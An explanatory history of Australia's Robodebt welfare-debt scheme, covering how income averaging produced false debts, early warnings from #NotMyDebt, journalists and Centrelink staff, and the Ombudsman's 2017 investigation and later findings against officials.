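# Early warnings about Robodebt: the Ombudsman, the Senate inquiries and #NotMyDebt

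## How Robodebt calculated debts and why the method failed

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded welfare repayments from people who often owed less than it claimed, or nothing. It spread the pay that employers had reported to the tax office evenly over a period of employment and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight. The government later conceded that debts calculated this way were unlawful. The scheme continued for almost three years after faults were first reported in late 2016 by people who had received debts, campaigners, journalists, lawyers, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (the independent office that investigates complaints about federal agencies) and a Senate committee.

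The Department of Human Services (DHS), now called Services Australia, designed and operated Robodebt. It also ran Centrelink, the government programme that pays Australian welfare benefits. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law, and the Australian Taxation Office supplied the income data. "Robodebt" began as a popular name and became the official one for the whole scheme, including its first year, when staff did the calculations by hand. DHS released the automated version, the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), in stages from July 2016.

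The OCI software applied a fixed set of rules, which people had written in advance, to each case. The "robo" in Robodebt can mislead, because the system did not use machine learning or adjust itself based on earlier cases.

### From data match to debt collector

The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), gave the most detailed account from the time in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. For each financial year, DHS sent the tax office the names, birth dates and past addresses of people who had received income support. The tax office matched them to its own records and sent back the income their employers had reported. DHS then compared that income with the total the person had declared to Centrelink. If the gap exceeded a minimum amount, it counted as a "discrepancy". DHS treated roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year as likely overpayments.

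DHS then sent a letter, either to the person's account on myGov, the government's online portal, or to their last known address. Many of these people had stopped receiving Centrelink payments years before and had since moved. In the version that ran until January 2017, people had 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. The letter did not include the phone number of the DHS team that handled these cases. Anyone who had not gone online after 14 days got a reminder.

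Those who did log in saw the tax office figures on a series of screens, where they could accept them or enter their actual pay for each fortnight. The OCI averaged income whenever it lacked those fortnightly figures, either because the person never replied or because they accepted the yearly total. If they filled in only some fortnights, the system spread the remaining income over the others. It also used the tax office data when DHS considered someone's own figures unreasonable and the person could not verify them.

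People could easily make the mistake of accepting the yearly income total because it was often correct. Glenn describes a casual security guard, "Mr S", whose pay changed with his shifts and who said he had claimed unemployment benefit only in periods when he had no work. In October 2016 he confirmed his yearly income online. The next day he received a letter claiming a debt of $3,777.43. DHS reduced the debt to zero after he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail about his earnings.

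Once the OCI had calculated a debt, it automatically sent out a debt notice, usually with a ten per cent recovery fee. The Social Security Act imposes this fee when a debt arises because someone refused or failed to give information about their income, or knowingly or recklessly gave false information. Anyone with a reasonable excuse is exempt. The early OCI assessed this with a single on-screen question, which asked whether any personal factors had affected the person's ability to declare their income correctly. If they answered no, or never answered, the system added the fee. People saw the question before they knew they had a debt, so someone who believed they had reported honestly had good reason to answer no. DHS narrowed the automatic fee in early 2017, after the Ombudsman's office raised the problem.

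A private debt collector could then contact people who neither paid nor arranged to pay. Some told the Ombudsman's office that they first learned of the debt from the collector, because earlier letters had gone to an old address. The government also recovered debts by taking money directly from tax refunds, according to Services Australia's *notice of proposed settlement* (2025).

### Why a yearly total cannot show a fortnightly debt

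The income support a person in Australia may receive each fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight, not on earnings from six months earlier or later. Income tax is based on income for the whole year, so the tax office's figures normally give one annual total for a job and do not show when during the year the person earned it.

Suppose a casual employee remains employed by one company all year. The employee earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit in that time. In the other 13, the employee has no shifts, correctly reports no earnings and receives the full benefit, so the correct debt is zero. The real income tests were more complicated, but suppose that the first $100 of income in a fortnight does not affect the benefit and that each dollar above it cuts the benefit by 50 cents.

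The tax office, however, has a record of $13,000 in earnings for the year, while Centrelink has a record of none, because the employee had nothing to report while off benefit. Because the discrepancy is large, the case goes forward. Averaging divides $13,000 by 26 and assigns $500 to every fortnight. In each fortnight on benefit, the employee now appears to have earned $400 above the free amount, which would have cut the benefit by $200. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of $2,600, and the recovery fee raises it to $2,860. The fortnights the employee actually worked don't offset the debt, because Centrelink paid no benefit in them.

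Averaging can also understate a debt. If a person with the same earnings drew the full benefit all year and hid the work, the true overpayment would be $450 for each working fortnight, or $5,850 in all, provided that the full benefit is at least $450. Averaging would produce a debt of $200 for each of 26 fortnights, or $5,200, because it applies the $100 free amount even to fortnights without income. The method is reliable for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on income support have casual or seasonal work, or claim because a job has ended.

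Reported employment dates could make the problem worse. According to Glenn, the OCI spread income over the employment period the employer had reported, which was not always the whole year. But an employer might report a student who worked two weeks in each holiday as employed continuously from the first day to the last. The system would then attribute wages to the months of study, when the student had earned none.

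DHS had known of the problem for years. In its own operational guideline, it cautioned staff who checked income, "If income varied greatly during the year, the result may be incorrect". The guideline also stated that "Evidence is required to support the claim that a legally recoverable debt exists".

The method also had a legal defect, separate from the arithmetic. The law required an assessment of what a person had earned in the fortnight in question, and an average is not evidence of that, so even a debt that happened to be correct had the same flaw. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people involved in the scheme, recounts the findings of the royal commission under Catherine Holmes, which reported in 2023. The royal commission found that the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) did not calculate income as the Social Security Act required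 and that its results were frequently inaccurate. Internal advice at the Department of Social Services (DSS) had raised the legal doubt in 2014, before the scheme began.

### What automation changed

Averaging was not new. DHS told the Ombudsman's office that it had averaged income since the early 1980s where it lacked detailed information, but the older process used an average only as a last resort. A compliance officer first asked the person for payslips. If those did not settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to demand payroll records from the employer and entered the actual fortnightly pay into a debt calculator. The guideline allowed staff to use a yearly figure only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual fortnightly pay.

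Robodebt removed most of those steps. From July 2015, DHS staff stopped asking employers for records to calculate these debts. If a person did not reply, or replied incompletely, staff averaged the person's income. The OCI then automated the same approach. Averaging, once a last resort, had become the default, and the person now had to disprove the debt.

A 2015 pilot had already given DHS some idea of how often the default would apply, since only 40 per cent of people contacted the department after its first letter. The pilot produced a debt in 69.6 per cent of cases, the average debt was $2,546.21, and about two per cent of people appealed. The high rate of debts did not show that the debts were right, because in the pilot's first phase staff had worked them out by apportioning yearly earnings. The low rate of appeals was also weak evidence that the debts were right, since people who do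 not understand how a debt arose find it hard to dispute.

Disproving a debt meant finding old payslips. The OCI reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need records six or seven years old. The tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep their records for two years, and when the OCI began, DHS's website had told people to keep employment records for only six months. Some employers had closed or changed their payroll systems. A 2016 budget law had also repealed the six-year limit on proceedings to recover welfare debts, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring it.

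DHS could still have demanded the records from employers, which the people receiving its letters could not do. Sometimes it already had the information it needed on file, as in the case of "Ms H", another of Glenn's examples. The OCI spread her pay from one employer over the whole of 2010–11, although she had left that job in November 2010. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. But Centrelink had phoned or written to the employer in December 2010 and confirmed the date she left, and the note was still on her file. DHS eventually cut her debt from $5,874.53 to zero.

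Checking with employers took staff time, and dropping it was one of the main savings in the design. Under the old process DHS could investigate only about 20,000 of the highest-risk discrepancies a year. For 2016–17 it planned about 783,000 interventions, about 39 times as many. An intervention was a review and did not always end in a debt, but in the 2016 calendar year DHS sent OCI debt notices to 126,571 people. DHS had always started with the discrepancies most likely to be real overpayments, so it should have expected a larger share of the extra cases to have an innocent explanation.

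### Timeline and cost

The main dates, drawn largely from Glenn and the National Anti-Corruption Commission, are these:

- February–March 2015: DHS puts the proposal to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services. A Cabinet committee approves it on 25 March for the 2015–16 budget.
- May 2015: The government announces the measure in the budget.
- July 2015: DHS staff begin to apply the new method by hand, to 100,000 cases.
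- July–September 2016: DHS tries the OCI on about 1,000 cases and then releases it in full.
- January–April 2017: After public criticism, DHS pauses the OCI and revises its letters and screens. The system resumes after the Ombudsman reports in April.
- September 2019: The Solicitor-General advises the government that aspects of averaging do not comply with social security law.
- November 2019: The government stops raising debts on averaged income alone and consents to court orders in the Amato case that such a debt was unlawful.

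In May 2020 the government promised to repay 470,000 debts in full. A class action begun in 2019 settled in late 2020, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The class action included about 450,000 people, according to the newspaper Neos Kosmos, which puts the debts forgiven at $1.76 billion (all sums are in Australian dollars). That figure includes about $751 million that people had already paid, which the government refunded mostly in late 2020. The settlement also provided $112 million in compensation, which was not for distress or hardship. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* likens the compensation to the interest people could have earned on the money they had paid back.

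The royal commission later uncovered evidence that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account. In September 2024 the law firm Gordon Legal appealed against that settlement, and a year later the government agreed to a new one, which Justice Jonathan Beach approved on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that the new settlement is worth $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. That is an average of $3,800 each. The rest covers up to $13.5 million in legal costs and, according to the Attorney-General's Department, up to $60 million for administration. SBS News put the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

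In September 2026 Parliament passed a law that makes the new compensation payments tax-free and stops Centrelink from counting them as income when it calculates benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Claimants should receive the payments before the end of 2026.

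## Cases made public by #NotMyDebt, journalists and Centrelink staff

People complained publicly about Robodebt before anyone organised a campaign against it. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, promoted the automated system in a media release on 5 December 2016, about five months after it began operating. *High Farce* (Eltham, 2017) recounts that Tudge told a television programme the same day that people with welfare debts "may end up in prison". On 19 December a Twitter user protested about a $700 debt. In a post reproduced in Junkee's *Bludgers And Imaginary Debt*, the user wrote that Centrelink's system assumed earnings of $2,500 in a single week from a $40,000-a-year job.

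Politicians were hearing similar complaints. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of federal Parliament, recalls in *Royal commission blows lid on robodebt* (2023) that he took constituents' cases to the Ombudsman and ministers in 2016. He also called on Centrelink to shut the system down. DHS replied that it was not aware of any problems, according to a report by the radio programme Hack preserved in the AI Incident Database. Rachel Siewert, a Greens senator, wrote to Tudge just before Christmas asking him to suspend the programme, she said in the Australian Greens' *Government needs to stop incorrect debt letters*.

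### The #NotMyDebt campaign

Researchers who had followed the Twitter activity since 2016 wrote in The Conversation that the hashtag #NotMyDebt first trended on 26 December. Lyndsey Jackson, who built the campaign's website, said in an interview for RealKM's *Giving language to the people* that the campaign started over the long weekend that began on 30 December.

Asher Wolf, a freelance journalist and digital rights activist, had started investigating the debts and was posting about them on Twitter. Jackson was a web developer on maternity leave in Moonta, a small town in South Australia. She built the site with the government's version of Drupal, a free program for running websites, and Wolf promoted it to possible volunteers. Setting up the site and its social media accounts took three days, and over 200 people volunteered, according to the summary of a talk by Jackson (2017) in *Resisting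 Algorithms of Mass Destruction*. Many of the volunteers were women in regional areas who had left paid work to care for others, according to SBS's *Meet the regional mums taking on the government's automated debt recovery scheme*.

Jackson originally wanted to put news and explanations in one place. When she saw people describing their debts on social media, she thought 20 such stories would show a useful range of experiences. Volunteers looked for people discussing Robodebt on Facebook and Twitter and asked them to submit their stories to the site, which published them. More than 300 arrived in the first month or so, and the total had reached 1,231 by late 2019.

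The website also explained income averaging in plain language and gave advice on how to appeal. Volunteers answered emails and phone calls from people debt collectors were pursuing. Wolf later wrote in The Canberra Times that many people had worked backwards from their debts to find the mistake in the arithmetic.

GetUp, an Australian campaigning organisation, built a free online appeal tool called FraudStop. After a person filled in one form, FraudStop posted a formal appeal to Centrelink, requested the person's records under freedom of information law and alerted their local MP. The records request could help someone who no longer had payslips, though it could produce only documents the government still held. GetUp's fundraising page *Chip in to expand FraudStop!* says thousands of people had used the tool within about two years.

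The Twitter research found that about 100 accounts wrote around half of the early #NotMyDebt posts, and some 10,000 other accounts engaged with them. These figures cannot be used to estimate how many people had false debts, because anyone could join in and many people with debts did not use Twitter. After Labor lost the May 2019 election, a second wave of strongly pro-Labor accounts joined, so later activity reflected party politics as well as complaints about debts.

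Accounts differ on who coined "robodebt". The Conversation credits activists and SBS credits the media, while Wolf names Eltham and Belinda Barnet, a university lecturer. Eltham was using "robo-debt" in print by early January 2017. He called it a "catchy phrase" and preferred it to the government's name for the system, but did not say where it came from.

### What journalists reported

Several journalists had described the main fault by the first week of January 2017. Eltham, in the online magazine New Matilda, credited Christopher Knaus of the Guardian with detailed reporting and also mentioned Hack and the news site Crikey. Eureka Street reported that one of the Guardian's sources, a Centrelink worker, had reviewed hundreds of disputed debts and found only 20 to be genuine. However, Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, later called the mainstream coverage "patchy" and praised the people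 who had followed the scandal on Twitter.

Eltham spoke to more than 30 people who believed their debts were wrong. "Julie" said Centrelink had spread her yearly income over every fortnight instead of using the dates she had worked. "Angus" had corrected the same error and was waiting for a new assessment, but feared that a travel ban would stop him leaving for a university job in Germany. Another person paid after two weeks of calls and messages, without accepting that the debt was real.

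Most of these accounts were anonymous, and some people were still waiting for Centrelink to reassess them, so readers could not check each case. Eltham also overstated one point when he wrote that people with false debts could no longer leave the country. The law allowed travel bans only in particular circumstances.

The explanation of how the errors arose was easier to check. People who did not know one another described the same calculation, and a source inside Centrelink confirmed it. Simon Elvery had also found a DHS web page and posted it on Twitter. The page warned that for someone employed for only part of a year, "averaging over 12 months will not result in a correct result" if the person should have received the full benefit at other times.

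On 5 January Peter Martin (2017) wrote that Centrelink had reversed the usual burden of proof. In a second article, which the Sydney Morning Herald published late the next day, he argued that staff would break the law if they issued a debt notice without evidence of a debt. He also explained the mathematical flaw in averaging, a method the government gave up almost three years later.

Rick Morton is now one of the journalists most closely associated with Robodebt, largely for covering the royal commission and then writing the book *Mean Streak*, which Metacast's podcast episode *The woman who exposed Robodebt* recommends. This later work could draw on sworn evidence and internal documents that reporters did not have in 2016, so it is better treated as a history of the scheme than as an early warning.

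### How common were false debts?

The published cases showed that false debts occurred and how they arose, but could not show what share of all debts was false. People who wrote to #NotMyDebt or spoke to a journalist usually already thought Centrelink had made a mistake, and volunteers looked for such people. People who really owed the money had little reason to come forward, and those who had paid a false debt without checking it might not have known they had anything to report.

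The Guardian source's figure had a similar weakness. If only 20 of several hundred debts were genuine, at least nine in ten were wrong, but these were debts that people had disputed, and people are more likely to dispute a wrong debt than a right one. Martin mentioned what appears to be the same check but didn't say that the debts were disputed, so the result seemed to apply to debts in general. Dan Nicholson of Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, treated the error rate as an open question in the title of his article, *How often is the Centrelink data-matching scheme getting it wrong?* (2017).

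Christian Porter, the Minister for Social Services, who was standing in for Tudge over the holidays, said DHS had received only 276 complaints from 169,000 letters. But people were struggling to get through to Centrelink, and Porter would not reveal how many were disputing repayments. He also said eight in ten letters had uncovered a legitimate debt, but that figure relied on the system's own calculations.

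Services Australia later told the royal commission that staff had revised about 16 per cent of debts after reassessment or internal review, according to passages of the commission's report reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices. The true share of wrong debts was probably higher, because many people never asked for a review.

In 2014, before the scheme began, DHS compared debts calculated by averaging with debts worked out manually. Just over 95 per cent of the amounts differed, according to an official summary of the royal commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing, since a difference could be small or could mean that averaging had understated the debt. But the test was more useful than the published cases because it avoided their main weakness, which was that they depended on who complained.

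### Warnings from Centrelink staff

Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer in Queensland, began raising concerns in early 2016, before the automated system existed. She thought the new manual process did not gather enough information to investigate a discrepancy or calculate a debt properly. She told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then her director and assistant director.

On 25 January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, emailed staff about what she called misrepresentations in the media. She assured them that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated and recovered debts. Taylor replied that there had been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months" and that Campbell was being "misled", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

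Taylor had worked in compliance and knew which checks DHS had dropped, whereas each story on #NotMyDebt described the result for one person. Her argument did not require an estimate of how many debts were wrong. The royal commission found that Campbell's message to staff was false and that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor resigned in July 2017, feeling that she had "no other option", according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*.

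Campbell had received a similar warning a week earlier. On 19 January the Community and Public Sector Union, which represents Centrelink staff, passed on employees' concerns that DHS was issuing debts "where there is no proof that a debt exists". Neither the union nor the royal commission could find evidence of a reply.

Karen Harfield, the senior manager who had taken over the OCI's rollout, told the royal commission that on about 4 January she suggested declaring a "major incident", which would have led DHS to check whether the assumptions behind the scheme were still valid. She said her superior, Malisa Golightly, angrily dismissed the idea and told her to do as she was told. Other officers who had worked under Golightly gave the National Anti-Corruption Commission similar descriptions of her management, but these do not independently confirm Harfield's account of the conversation.

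The royal commission later recommended that Services Australia consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes and give managers a process for responding to staff feedback.

### The government's reply

Ministers and officials publicly defended the system and the way it calculated debts. Porter called it "about as reasonable a process as you could possibly derive". DHS told Eltham that the automated system "does not change how income is assessed or how debts are calculated". After Tudge returned from leave, he said of the system that "it is working" (Galloway, 2017, *Centrelink leaners and the cyber*). The royal commission found that DHS kept repeating standard lines to the media without critically checking whether they were accurate.

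Ministers and officials discussed the criticism more seriously in private. On 7 January Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull sent Martin's second article to Tudge and asked for comment. Tudge denied that DHS simply averaged income across 26 fortnights, but told Turnbull that Martin had identified a "key methodological change" from July 2015, which put more of the burden on recipients. When Tudge forwarded the article to his chief of staff, he called it the "clearest critique".

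Tudge did not yet have reliable information about how the system worked. An email answering his questions that morning wrongly stated that the tax office supplied income figures for each fortnight. The next day he asked how the system could identify a discrepancy when it presumably often lacked fortnightly data. Golightly then emailed colleagues her understanding of when the system calculated a debt automatically and asked whether it was correct.

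Mark Withnell, another senior DHS official, dismissed Martin's article as based on "inaccurate information". In his notes, he argued that a person who failed to respond was technically breaking the law, which would entitle DHS to act. But he added that someone "should check with Legals", so the legal question was still unresolved.

The criticism led DHS to make changes. From February to August 2017, it stopped applying averaged income to people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. It also added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. But Tudge would not reconsider the use of averaging or the requirement that people disprove their debts, even after the Australian Council of Social Service, a national welfare advocacy body, objected to both. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their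 families considered the scheme a factor. The royal commission found that he still failed to order a comprehensive review.

Tudge's office also tried to change the coverage. Rachelle Miller, his media adviser at the time, told the royal commission that he had firmly instructed her to "shut down" the story and that she placed articles with "friendly" media outlets, Crikey reported. *‘Shut this story down’* (The New Daily, 2023) reports her evidence that Tudge also asked for the Centrelink files of people who had criticised the scheme in the media. His office looked for examples of "legitimate debts", preferably large ones, and gave information to the press. The office chose these cases to make the system look accurate, so they were no more representative than the campaign's.

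In early 2017 the minister's office and DHS released personal information about a critic whom Wolf's article identifies as Andie Fox, a freelance writer who had published an account of her dealings with Centrelink. Wolf describes Fox's debt as a Robodebt, but the royal commission found that DHS had not raised it under the scheme. The commission examined the release because it was part of a strategy to discourage criticism of Robodebt.

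The acting privacy commissioner, Angelene Falk, had cleared the government over the release. The royal commission considered the wider use of recipients' information in the media and found that Tudge had abused his power as a minister. Tudge "strongly" rejected the finding, according to SBS's *'We're not bad people'*.

Miller said that fewer people spoke to the media after the release, "which was the intention". The royal commission accepted that critical stories might have declined partly for other reasons, but inferred that the release was largely responsible. People still sent their experiences to #NotMyDebt, which received roughly 900 of its 1,231 stories after the first month or so.

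## The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

Campaigners and journalists had shown how false debts arose, but they could not inspect DHS's records, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff could. The Ombudsman's staff were already questioning DHS about the OCI on 22 December 2016, about a week before the #NotMyDebt campaign began, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). On 11 January 2017 the office notified DHS, DSS and their ministers of an own motion investigation, meaning one opened on the office's own initiative.

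Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published the results on 10 April. His staff had looked into individual complaints, visited DHS for two days in January, read internal documents and met legal services and community organisations. Glenn did not assess the policy reasons for the scheme or the use of private debt collectors.

The office received 241 complaints about OCI debts from November 2016 to January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman told Parliament that the total since November had reached 331 by the end of March. These numbers don't measure how common false debts were. Press coverage prompted some people to check their accounts, and Glenn noted that many complainants wrongly believed they had an OCI debt.

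### What the complaints showed

Glenn described nine complaints. DHS had claimed a debt in eight of them, and it later reduced or cancelled seven of those debts. The person with the eighth debt was still waiting for a review.

| Complainant | Debt first claimed | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 |
| Ms C | $4,386.09 | $507.55 |
| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 |
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 |
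| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 |
| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 |
| Mr J | $92.28 | $0 |

In total, DHS first claimed $20,689.41 from these seven people. After reassessment it claimed $1,717.34, about eight per cent of the original amount.

Ms D had worked casually for three employers in 2014–15. She had her payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly pay, and she accepted the yearly figures. She asked online for a reassessment and said she received a text message at 2 am the next day upholding the debt. DHS reduced the debt only after she took her payslips to a Centrelink office and a specialist redid the calculation.

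Staff errors also affected Ms H. Centrelink already had on file the date she left her job, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked for the whole year. DHS then mistakenly wrote to her that she did not need to take further action, and eight days later a debt collector demanded immediate payment.

Ms C had agreed to pay $500 at once and $80 a week. On 4 January 2017 she emailed the Minister for Social Services, saying she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. DHS does not appear to have treated the email as a complaint. Thirteen days later, it cut her debt by 88 per cent.

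These cases were stronger evidence than anonymous stories, because investigators could compare what people said with DHS's records. But, like the published stories, they came only from people who had complained.

Glenn's investigation weakened one of DHS's defences, that complaints amounted to less than one per cent of the letters it had sent. He found that DHS had not recorded some people's concerns as complaints, and suggested that reassessments had settled many others before they reached the complaints service.

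### The disputed 20 per cent

About 20 per cent of people who received a first letter from the OCI explained the discrepancy and turned out to have no debt. Some critics had treated this figure as the system's error rate. Glenn rejected the label because it was reasonable for DHS to ask about a discrepancy, and asking did not mean it had raised a debt. The old manual process had produced similar results, from 17.23 per cent in 2007–08 to 25.5 per cent in 2009–10.

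Glenn was right that the figure was not an error rate, but it did not confirm Porter's claim that eight in ten letters had uncovered a legitimate debt.

The similarity to the old process was not reassuring either. Glenn acknowledged in a footnote that the full rollout, which reached lower-risk cases, might include a larger proportion with no debt. If so, the 20 per cent figure should have risen. It did not, possibly because averaging turned some innocent discrepancies into debts.

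Glenn's staff asked DHS whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and too low, and DHS replied that it had not. Glenn concluded that DHS therefore could not say how many debts were wrong or by how much. Yet DHS could have answered part of the question from its own 2014 comparison of averaged and manual calculations.

### The eight recommendations

Glenn recommended that DHS:

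1. reassess the ten per cent recovery fee when people with OCI debts raised concerns or asked for a reassessment;
2. explain averaging in its first letters and put the helpline number on the front page;
3. warn people on screen that averaged debts might be less accurate;
4. check its own files, and use its legal powers to get records from employers or banks when people could not reasonably get them;
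5. improve its helpline, public information, staff training and handling of complaints;
6. offer staff help to more groups of vulnerable people;
7. consider phoning vulnerable people who did not reply, and consult organisations about their difficulties;
8. evaluate the OCI and consider how to reduce the risk of claiming too much before expanding it further.

The fourth recommendation would have restored part of the old process, but only for people who asked for help. People who never replied would still have had their income averaged. Glenn also suggested testing a sizeable sample of OCI debts, including those of people who had not replied, but did not make this a formal recommendation.

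None of the Ombudsman's eight recommendations was for DHS to stop averaging. On the day the report was published, Senator Rachel Siewert objected that the system still averaged the pay of people with intermittent work, according to the Australian Greens' *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system* (2017).

### Accuracy and legality

Glenn wrote that OCI debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" at the time of the decision. This claim was much weaker than it sounds, because software can divide a yearly total correctly and still produce a false debt. Glenn added that incomplete information could affect the amount of a debt.

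The Commonwealth Ombudsman was more critical in his press statement, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017). He said that problems with the system's design and DHS's communication had "affected the quality of decisions made by the OCI".

Glenn came closest to a statement about legality in Appendix B, where he discussed how the system handled leave pay, allowances and other kinds of income. He called the OCI's business rules "comprehensive" and wrote that they "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". He added that the calculation relied on people entering their income correctly for each fortnight.

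When he discussed averaging in the appendix, Glenn noted the mismatch between yearly tax data and a fortnightly income test, and quoted the warnings in DHS's own guideline. But he did not say whether the law allowed DHS to base a debt on an average. He did say that one legal question about the recovery fee, whether DHS's safeguards were enough, "can only be answered by the courts".

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later said Glenn had determined that the OCI was operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements, citing the page with his comment on the business rules. That comment does not support such a broad conclusion, although a reader could easily take it that way. The royal commission read the report differently and criticised the office for abstaining from comment on whether averaging was lawful.

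The office was aware of the legal question. After a briefing on 6 January, its staff noted that DHS was to send them the legal provision DHS said allowed averaging. Appendix B cites no such provision.

### How DHS tried to shape the report

On 30 January Glenn's staff sent DHS an outline of the report and invited comments. Michael Robinson, a DHS manager, told colleagues this was a chance to "effectively co-write the report". He expected the Ombudsman's office, which was short of time, to copy and paste much of the wording DHS suggested.

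Jonathan Hutson, a more senior official, wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He believed some of the outline relied on incorrect press reports. Malisa Golightly agreed that DHS should challenge the outline strongly. These emails show what DHS officials wanted, but not which sentences in the final report came from DHS.

On 23 January Annette Musolino, DHS's chief counsel, also listed several possible legal issues with the scheme, including the central one of whether DHS could lawfully average income when it had no other information. She recommended a full legal review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Golightly appears to have decided against one. On 24 January DHS sent the Ombudsman's office legal advice about the OCI's processes, but not about its method of calculating income.

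### The 2014 legal advice

In late 2014 DSS had asked its own lawyers about the proposal that became Robodebt. They advised that using averaged income to calculate entitlements might not be consistent with social security law. DSS officials repeated their objections to DHS in early 2015. In February, DHS told the Minister for Social Services that, according to DSS, the law would have to change.

The objections then disappeared from the proposal. According to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation. She found that Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled two DSS officials by telling them the new system would not involve averaging. He had also removed references to averaging from the budget proposal and added a statement that the way DHS assessed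 income would not change.

On 15 January 2017, the day before DSS first met the Ombudsman's investigators, a DSS official found the 2014 advice and circulated it to senior colleagues. On a call that afternoon, DHS told DSS that it used averaging as a "last resort". Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, said this surprised her because she thought DHS had accepted her department's objections. She asked for new legal advice.

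The lawyers were asked whether DHS could lawfully average a person's income as a last resort when the person had supplied no information about when they earned it. Anne Pulford, the DSS lawyer who took the request, recalled hearing that the department needed a legal justification. On 24 January she replied that "the answer is yes", but stressed that the advice was general and did not consider the source of the data. The royal commission found that the advice was incorrect and that pressure on Pulford had influenced it.

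On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for any legal advice it had received about averaging, past or present. What followed, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission reconstructed it, was this:

- 21–22 February: Pulford finds the 2014 advice and says it falls within the request. Policy staff disagree at first, but accept her view after her manager supports it.
- 23 February, 11 am: A DSS official drafts a reply that includes both the 2014 and 2017 advice.
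- 23 February, 3:35 pm: Wilson receives only the 2017 advice for approval. She replies at 4:10, "Thanks – fine to go".
- 23 February, 4:21 pm: DSS sends the Ombudsman's office the 2017 advice without the 2014 advice. It attaches the condition that the office not mention the advice in any report.
- 24 February: The office asks for DSS's advice that the law would have to change. It has learned of this advice from the February 2015 ministerial brief, which DHS had supplied on 20 January.
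- 1 March: DSS sends both pieces of advice, with an explanation of why it no longer thinks a change in the law necessary.

According to the explanation, DHS "took DSS' concerns into account and made adjustments to the process". In fact, DHS was still averaging the income of people who did not reply, as it had first proposed. The day before, Pulford had told colleagues that DSS policy staff had become more comfortable with averaging, but that this did not "represent a change in the legal position".

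### The finding against Serena Wilson

Kilgour concluded that Wilson had twice intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by leaving the 2014 advice out of the first reply and by approving the false explanation in the second.

No document shows who removed the 2014 advice from the draft, and none of the officials could remember. Wilson eventually conceded that she had probably done it. The evidence of her role in the second reply was more direct. She had helped to raise DSS's original objections and had learned in January that DHS was averaging after all. She had the text for almost three hours before approving it, and asked for one change, to replace "smoothing" with "apportioning".

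Wilson's lawyers argued that she had relied on her staff, had little time, and had nothing to gain because the OCI belonged to DHS. Kilgour rejected each point. In her view, Wilson had reason to fear severe criticism for letting DSS accept the scheme against its own legal advice.

Kilgour was less severe about the meeting on 16 January. The royal commission had found that Wilson and Catherine Halbert, another senior DSS official, should have used the meeting to tell the investigators about the 2014 advice. Kilgour thought the meeting was only meant to settle the scope of the investigation, and was not persuaded that Wilson had misled anyone there.

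The royal commission had also found that Halbert knew the explanation of 1 March was false. But she had played no part in the 2015 discussions that led DSS to drop its objections, and had pieced together what happened from documents and colleagues. Kilgour accepted that Halbert might have written the explanation honestly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* cleared four people of corrupt conduct: Halbert, Musolino, Kathryn Campbell and Scott Morrison.

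The findings of corrupt conduct against Wilson and Withnell are not criminal convictions. Kilgour had to be "reasonably satisfied" on the balance of probabilities, with stronger evidence required for more serious allegations. A criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors could not use key admissions made during the investigation. Kilgour therefore did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution.

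### The royal commission's verdict on the Ombudsman

Wilson's conduct only partly explains why the report did not address legality. From 20 January the office had the ministerial brief, which recorded that DSS thought the law would have to change. From 1 March, 40 days before Glenn published the report, it also had the 2014 advice. DSS had given it a false reason to discount that advice, but the two legal opinions still appeared to conflict. Glenn could have said that the legality of averaging was unresolved.

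The royal commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good". An earlier draft of the report discussed legality, but the office left that text out of the published version. The OCI resumed after the report appeared, and DHS had an independent finding that its debts were accurate on the available information.

In a 2019 follow-up, Michael Manthorpe, by then the Ombudsman, examined whether DHS and DSS had carried out the eight recommendations and whether these had worked. On 3 April the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that he had found "significant progress". Better letters and more help could prevent some false debts, but they did not make averaging lawful. The Solicitor-General advised the government of the legal problem five months later.

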